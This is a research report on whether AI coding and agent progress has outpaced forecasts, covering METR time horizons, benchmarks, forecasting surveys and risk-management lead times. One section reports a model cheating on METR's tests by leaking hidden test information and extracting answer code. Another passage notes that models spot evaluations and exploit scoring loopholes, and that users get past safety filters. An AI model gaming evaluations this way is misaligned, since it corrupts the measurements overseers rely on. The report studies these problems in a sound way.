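# Whether AI progress in coding and agentic tasks has outrun expectations, and what that means for the pace of risk management

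## What it means for AI progress to outrun expectations

Artificial intelligence systems that write software and work through long tasks on their own have improved quickly since 2024. Most of them are built on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and code and uses them to produce new text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit on AI safety, found that by the end of 2025 these systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

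Forecasters, AI companies and governments disagree about whether gains like this should have surprised anyone. The disagreement matters because people who prepare tests, safeguards and laws have to guess what AI systems will be able to do by the time their work is finished.

### What a coding agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it and responds to errors itself. A chatbot only produces text, so a person who asks it for a program has to copy the code into a file, run it and come back with any errors.

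*How Claude Code works* describes what Anthropic's agent might do when a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent uses tools to run the tests, read the error messages, search the project for the relevant files, read them, edit the faulty code and run the tests again. Without these tools, the same model could only reply in text. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next one. A single task can take dozens of actions, and the user can interrupt at any point.

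Long tasks are hard for agents because small errors add up. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right, and no way to notice a mistake, would finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. When writing software, an agent can run tests to catch mistakes, which is one reason software suits agents better than most other work. Developers can also use such checks in training to reward a model automatically for code that passes. Agents still fail in odd ways. Bengio and colleagues mention that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task.

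### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A coding benchmark might give every system the same few hundred software bugs and count how many each one fixes. Benchmarks are useful to forecasters, who can predict a score in advance and check it later. They are less useful for judging how well systems do ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real use, partly because the tests leave out the complications of real projects and partly because some models' training data included the questions.

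Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a ratio, R, which is the gap between the highest and fifth-highest model scores divided by the expected error in that gap. Its saturation index, exp(−R²), runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study showed saturation.

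The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for judging any one of them. Suppose the five best models score between 93% and 95% on a benchmark of 400 questions. The default formula uses the square root of the number of questions, here 20, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate, and gives an index of about 0.93, in the highest band. Using all 400 questions would give about 0.24, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues found that the two methods ranked their benchmarks similarly but put only 18.3% of them in the same band. They also use a separate term, stagnation, for cases where scores cluster well below the achievable maximum, since a new kind of model may pull ahead again. The index cannot distinguish these cases from clustering near the maximum, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

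A saturated benchmark can understate how far progress has exceeded a forecast. If a forecaster expected 90% and systems score 97%, the forecast is off by only seven points, however much more the systems could do on harder questions. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that remain useful after any one benchmark saturates. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

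### Medians and intervals

The usual summary of a survey of forecasters is the median forecast, the value that half of the forecasts lie above and half below. A forecast interval is the range in which a forecaster expects the result to fall with a stated probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 50% interval from 2039 (25% chance by then) to 2065 (75%). If such a system arrived in 2041, it would be nine years ahead of the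 median but still inside the interval, so the experts could fairly call it early without calling their forecast a failure.

A result far outside what forecasters thought possible is more serious. In 2021, one group thought it extremely unlikely that a model would score above 20% on a set of contest mathematics problems, but a model reached 50% within about a year, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

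A median can also hide a good deal of disagreement, so "experts expected" is shorthand for a range of forecasts. In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave about 30% or less.

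### Whose expectations

Arguments about AI progress draw on the expectations of several different groups. The general public usually expects the least progress. LEAP includes about 1,400 members of the public, many of them keen participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. In 71% of the comparisons in the first surveys, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts'.

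Surveys often group AI researchers, the people who build and study the systems, with other "experts". LEAP's expert panel, for example, began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The mix seems to matter little. When the institute compared these professions with one another, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the number expected by chance.

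LEAP includes 60 superforecasters, people with a tested record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. That skill may not carry over to a technology that grows exponentially. On most LEAP questions, their forecasts are statistically indistinguishable from those of the experts. Where the two groups differ, superforecasters usually expect less progress.

Short-timeline forecasters expect AI systems to take over most AI research within a few years. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025 and has revised its estimates since. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, still put only a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group uses that term for roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.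 Even these forecasters can be surprised by the pace of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described a later acceleration as very unexpected.

Leaders of AI companies have also made predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious that August. He thought something one could reasonably call general intelligence might come in five to ten years. Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also have a product to sell and investors to persuade. Their predictions are hard to score because they rarely come with a probability or a test that would settle them.

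The same result can come later than one group expected and earlier than another did. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. When the survey opened, AI had reached that success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If a model reaches the eight-hour mark in 2029, it will be a year later than the superforecasters expected, a year earlier than the experts did and eight years earlier than the public did. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress here, which is unusual for them, so it is risky to infer a group's forecast from its reputation.

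### Fast, accelerating, and faster than forecast

Saying that AI progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that it has beaten forecasts are three different claims, though people often treat them as one. The first compares progress with something outside AI, such as the spread of earlier technologies or the time a legislature needs to pass a law. The second requires knowing the earlier rate of progress on the same measure. The third requires a prediction, recorded beforehand, for that measure and date.

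Progress can be fast without accelerating or outrunning expectations. Suppose the best system's time horizon is ten minutes in one January, one hour a year later and six hours the January after that. Sixfold growth in a year is fast by almost any standard, but it is not acceleration, since the horizon also grew sixfold the year before. Whether it outran expectations depends on the forecast. If two forecasters saw the one-hour figure and predicted eight hours and three hours for the following January, the first overestimated progress and the second underestimated it.

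The size of the colleague's error depends on whether progress is measured in hours gained or in doublings. The pace ratio is actual progress divided by forecast progress over the same period, so a value above 1 means progress was faster than forecast. The colleague's ratio is 2.5 in hours gained (five divided by two) and about 1.6 in doublings. Doublings are usually the fairer measure for a quantity that grows by multiplication.

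In practice, claims about acceleration and claims about forecasts can depend on the same estimate. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This claim about acceleration concerns scores on well-specified tests at one company. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI itself, and concluded that this part was five months ahead of the forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for its estimate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it, so outsiders cannot properly check either claim.

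Two commentators reached opposite conclusions that autumn about forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked mainly at superforecasters, AI experts and the public, and concluded that they had underestimated progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concluded that those forecasts were far too high. They assessed different forecasters on different measures, so both could be right.

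### What risk management involves

Risk management means identifying, measuring and reducing the harms a system could cause, and it involves developers, outside evaluators and governments. Evaluators test whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. They need time to build good tests and to establish that the results can be trusted, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in the scoring, as Bengio and colleagues report. Developers and legislators also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, that require stronger safeguards. To set one, they have to work out how a harm would come about and agree on which test result counts as reaching the threshold. A developer may then make an if-then commitment, a promise to apply a named safeguard once a model reaches the threshold. Safeguards,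 such as filters that block dangerous requests, need rounds of attack and repair, and users can still sometimes get past them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Major legislation is slower still, typically taking years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

The lead time of a safeguard or rule is the time it needs before it takes effect. If a safeguard has a lead time of 18 months, somebody has to start work 18 months before the systems that need it appear, and the only guide to that date is a forecast. People can plan around even very fast progress if the forecast is right, but if progress is faster than forecast, the safeguard comes late even though everyone kept to the schedule. Starting much earlier risks fixing the wrong rules in place, which is one side of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence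 dilemma.

The first remaining question is whether AI progress in coding and other long, many-step tasks has outrun expectations since 2024, and if so, whose expectations, on which measures, and whether in real work as well as in tests. The second is what the forecasters' track record implies about how early developers, evaluators and legislators need to act.

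## What benchmarks and task-length measurements show

Most arguments about the pace of AI agents refer to one chart, METR's plot of models' time horizons against their release dates. Unlike a score out of 100, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, and its unit, an hour of work, is familiar. But the measure is easy to misread without knowing how METR gets a figure like "12 hours" from a set of test tasks.

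### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to complete them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. The professionals start each task without prior context. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and warns that people who do equivalent work every day would probably need less time.

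METR then runs the model on every task several times, usually six to eight, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The formula describes each model with two numbers, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

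Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. With only two task lengths, the curve fits both points exactly. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), fall from 1.39 to −1.39 while ln t rises by ln 16, or 2.77, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

If the model instead passed 40% of its attempts at the eight-hour tasks, β would drop to about 0.65 and the 50% horizon would more than double, to about 4.3 hours, while the 80% horizon would stay at 30 minutes. A handful of results on long tasks can therefore change the headline 50% figure a great deal.

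The gap between the two horizons is also wide for real models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being about even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

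Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained in a review of its modelling choices later that month.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR calls the current version of its measurements Time Horizon 1.1. These are some of the models that it covers:

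| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
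| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's launch of this version in January 2026, before the correction, and the last two come from later updates. METR calculates each confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. On these figures, the horizon grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in just under two and a half years.

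How quickly the horizon doubles depends on where one starts counting. METR originally reported, in March 2025, a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it compared the old set of tasks with the new one over several periods:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
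| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the 196-day doubling time for the new suite is partly based on old results. The growth rates in the last column, calculated from the doubling times, depend heavily on the choice of window. Extrapolating from the trend since 2019 suggests that models' time horizons will grow less than fourfold in a year, compared with seventeenfold if the trend since 2024 is used.

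The doubling time gets shorter on both the old and new task suites when measured over later periods, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration, though they did make it steeper. When METR changed the suite, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The 89-day figure is the least reliable of these figures because the new suite covers only 11 models that were the best available on release, and fewer still from 2024 onwards. The March correction matters fairly little here, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, while the 89-day rate implies roughly eight doublings in two years.

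Most later estimates of the doubling time are a little longer than 89 days. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that METR's 80% horizons were doubling every 4.2 months. A doubling time of about four months, or an eightfold increase each year, seems the safest summary of the period since 2024.

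By the time METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, its test suite had few tasks hard enough for the best models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. For several months, nobody could use the chart to tell whether the best models were on, above or below the trend.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months,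 close to the earlier estimates.

The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that no program can check such work, which makes it harder to train for than code. The rapid trend therefore describes the work that best suits AI training, which includes much of coding but not deciding what to build or which research direction to pursue.

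### Whether other measures agree

The ECI draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The pace seems to have stayed close to that. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

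Naam notes that, among the models METR measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with roughly every five-point rise in the ECI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Those rates are very near METR's trend, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the five-point rule comes from METR's data. The ECI does add evidence that the change of pace around 2024 extends beyond METR's tasks. It shows little sign of a second acceleration across the industry in 2026. Anthropic's own index started to climb faster in late 2025, but it tracks only that company's models, which were partly catching up with the leaders.

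A single index can also hide differences between fields. In autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra owed its lead partly to a record 170 in mathematics. On software engineering, Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

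The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills are useful because a different evaluator chose the tasks. The institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 the newest models had exceeded that trend too.

At this pace, ordinary benchmarks have not stayed difficult for long. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

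That last result also shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with one that used memory features OpenAI had designed. Comparing the March figure with the 99.9% would count a change of harness as progress in the model.

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, in August 2024. In February 2026, it declared that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or one in six of the full set) had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

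Faulty tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified and leaked problems raise them, so a plateau is weak evidence that coding ability has stopped improving. A rise might come partly from models remembering leaked problems.

### How far to trust the long horizons

To measure the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has few of them. In January 2026 its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

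The times are uncertain even for tasks that people have completed. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

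Small changes to the analysis have large effects. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

Even more oddly, failing very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a few seconds, but models sometimes do. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. METR tried replacing every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon almost doubled,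 to over two hours.

Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also gave recent models lower 50% horizons and often higher 80% horizons. These estimates generally stayed inside the published intervals. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore better read as somewhere between most of a working day and several days, with some reason to think the true value is in the lower part of that range.

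Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect any single horizon. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the growth rate would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

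This analysis is by one pseudonymous blogger, and AI wrote most of the code, but the logic is sound. The blogger also notes that the trend could be affected if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the size of the error would depend on task length. METR has not released the data needed to test this.

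#### Cheating

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol for testing before releasing the model in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In some attempts, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) counts this as cheating because the model exploits the test instead of solving the task.

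Depending on how METR scored those attempts, Sol's 50% horizon came to about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolated far beyond the longest task. The choice of scoring rule can move the estimate from 11 to 270 hours, which is between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time.

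METR has since relied on a wider range of evidence. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of conceptual arguments. Tests like these can provide more information about particular skills, but readers cannot place the results on the old chart.

#### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the tasks are so contrived, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR itself lists many of the differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake.

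METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. These findings are a good reason not to equate a 12-hour horizon with 12 hours of an employee's work, but they are a weaker argument against the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although at very different levels, and a constant gap between clean and messy tasks would not change the doubling time.

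Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than benchmark scores suggest. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours there rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

### How much independent evidence there is

METR's measurements now appear in so many forecasts and charts that they can look like many separate findings. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. It uses records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 were closed (the developer keeps the model's internal parameters private) and 35 were open-weight (anyone can download them).

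Costa wanted to relate a model's ability to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. He found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems but only eight of the closed ones. METR horizons were available for 26 systems, all closed, and only seven systems had both a horizon and a compute estimate.

Seven systems are enough to fit a trend line but too few to show what caused the trend. The better models might have longer horizons because of more compute, better algorithms, better data or more computing time during the test. The cause matters for forecasting because, if compute has driven most of the growth, horizons should grow more slowly once companies can no longer increase their spending so fast, and a forecast that extends the trend by date will miss the slowdown. Public data are not enough to determine the cause, and developers are disclosing less. None of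 the closed systems from 2026 in Costa's sample had a public compute estimate.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in the record (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. That number would match a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 models, and METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. Costa calculates that the whole record is less diverse than one drawn equally from two sources. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, the error will affect all 52 findings.

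The audit also raises a problem for comparisons between versions of METR's suite. Using seven models that METR had tested on both, Costa found that each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two series without adjustment would therefore show some extra acceleration that came from the change of tasks. The same caution applies to the rise from "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 to about a working week in November. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models tested on both suites, with similar noise.

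Costa chose his 62 systems for this analysis rather than taking a census, so his percentages do not describe all research on AI progress. He also did not find that progress has been slower than METR reports. His audit supports the narrower conclusion that the public data can show fast growth on METR's tasks but cannot establish its cause or provide 52 independent confirmations of it. The ECI and the UK institute's cyber tests make the acceleration since 2024 more credible than METR's chart would alone. They are much weaker evidence of whether the best model's horizon is 10 hours or 40, which also affects any forecast of when models will reach a particular task length.

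## Surveys and forecasting panels scored against results

Few public predictions about AI are precise enough to check, but several surveys contain some that are. The answers to enough of their questions are now known to show which groups' forecasts were too low, and on which questions.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The easiest survey to score is one that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. It asked 421 people to predict where a set of measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter, and a few were well-known forecasters. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group was bullish about AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply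 than people.

Five questions were about benchmarks. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld covers simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 real software bugs.

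| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
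| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Three rows have two starting values because results for OpenAI's o3 model came out while people were still answering.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench result may understate progress, since it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and other new models might have done better. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because people who answered before o3's results gave a median around 30% below the final score, while those who answered afterwards overshot by around 10%.

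Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time if respondents judged their uncertainty well. On the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%. That is a very good record for year-ahead forecasts of a fast-moving technology.

### Why percentage points mislead

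The median forecast missed the Cybench result by 20 percentage points and the SWE-bench Verified result by seven. Comparing these errors in points can mislead, because each point gained near the top of the scale removes a larger share of the remaining failures. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in 50, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them.

Log-odds deal with this by comparing successes with failures. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The pace ratio is the actual rise in log-odds divided by the forecast rise.

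On Cybench, the starting score was 35%, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. In log-odds, these scores are −0.62, 0.49 and 1.52. Forecasters expected a rise of 1.11 in log-odds and the actual rise was 2.14, so the pace ratio is about 1.9.

Measured in log-odds, the SWE-bench Verified score rose about half as much as forecast. It started at 71.7% (log-odds of 0.93) and was forecast to reach 88% (1.99), but reached 80.9% (1.44). The actual rise was therefore 0.51, compared with an expected 1.06. Some respondents reasoned from the older figure of 55% (0.20), and from that starting point the actual rise was 0.7 times the expected one.

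Progress on Cybench was almost twice as fast as the median forecast, while progress on SWE-bench Verified was about half as fast. OSWorld progress was about 1.4 times as fast as forecast, and FrontierMath progress roughly matched the forecast. The geometric mean of the four ratios of actual to forecast progress is 1.1, or 1.2 with the older SWE-bench baseline, so this group very slightly underestimated the pace of progress on average.

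The calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. If faulty problems capped SWE-bench Verified at 90%, the forecast of 88% would have been almost at the ceiling, and the ratio would drop to about 0.3. Epoch AI thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, so it was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. OpenAI's later audit put the share with faulty tests at about one in six, which may explain some of the shortfall. This benchmark is the only clear case of coding progress falling behind the group's forecast, and it is also the most doubtful measure.

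### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings of its models. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three happened. The median forecast on a fourth question, about persuasion, was 40%, but that question was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

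Epoch AI treats the first two forecasts as correct and the weapons forecast as too low, but one event cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong. The three medians add up to about one and a half expected increases, and three occurred. That points towards faster progress than forecast but could easily be chance. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, and several respondents thought it would be reluctant to raise them.

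Revenue was the largest miss. The three companies' annualised revenue (the latest month's rate over a full year) was almost twice what the median respondent predicted, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Part of the error came from the survey's $4.7 billion baseline, which used an August 2024 estimate for OpenAI. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but from the correct baseline it grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used the annualised figure and only two clearly used the total.

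Revenue forecasts have continued to be too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they were already at $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. However, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

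By contrast, respondents overestimated the growth in public concern. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise roughly fivefold, to 2%, but it rose by about half, to 0.6%. Some had expected job losses or safety fears to push AI to the top of public debate during 2025. A few survey answers can shift such low percentages considerably, but not enough to explain the gap between the forecast and the result.

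### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

AI Digest's respondents had sought out a survey about AI. Panels of recruited experts and superforecasters have predicted benchmark results less accurately, and their record goes back further.

In 2021, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the best model would score 57% by June 2022 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects. The best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, their central forecast was about 13%, and a model reached 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the forecasting contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH. His forecasts a year later were much more accurate, according to Planned Obsolescence, with the mid-2023 results falling at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

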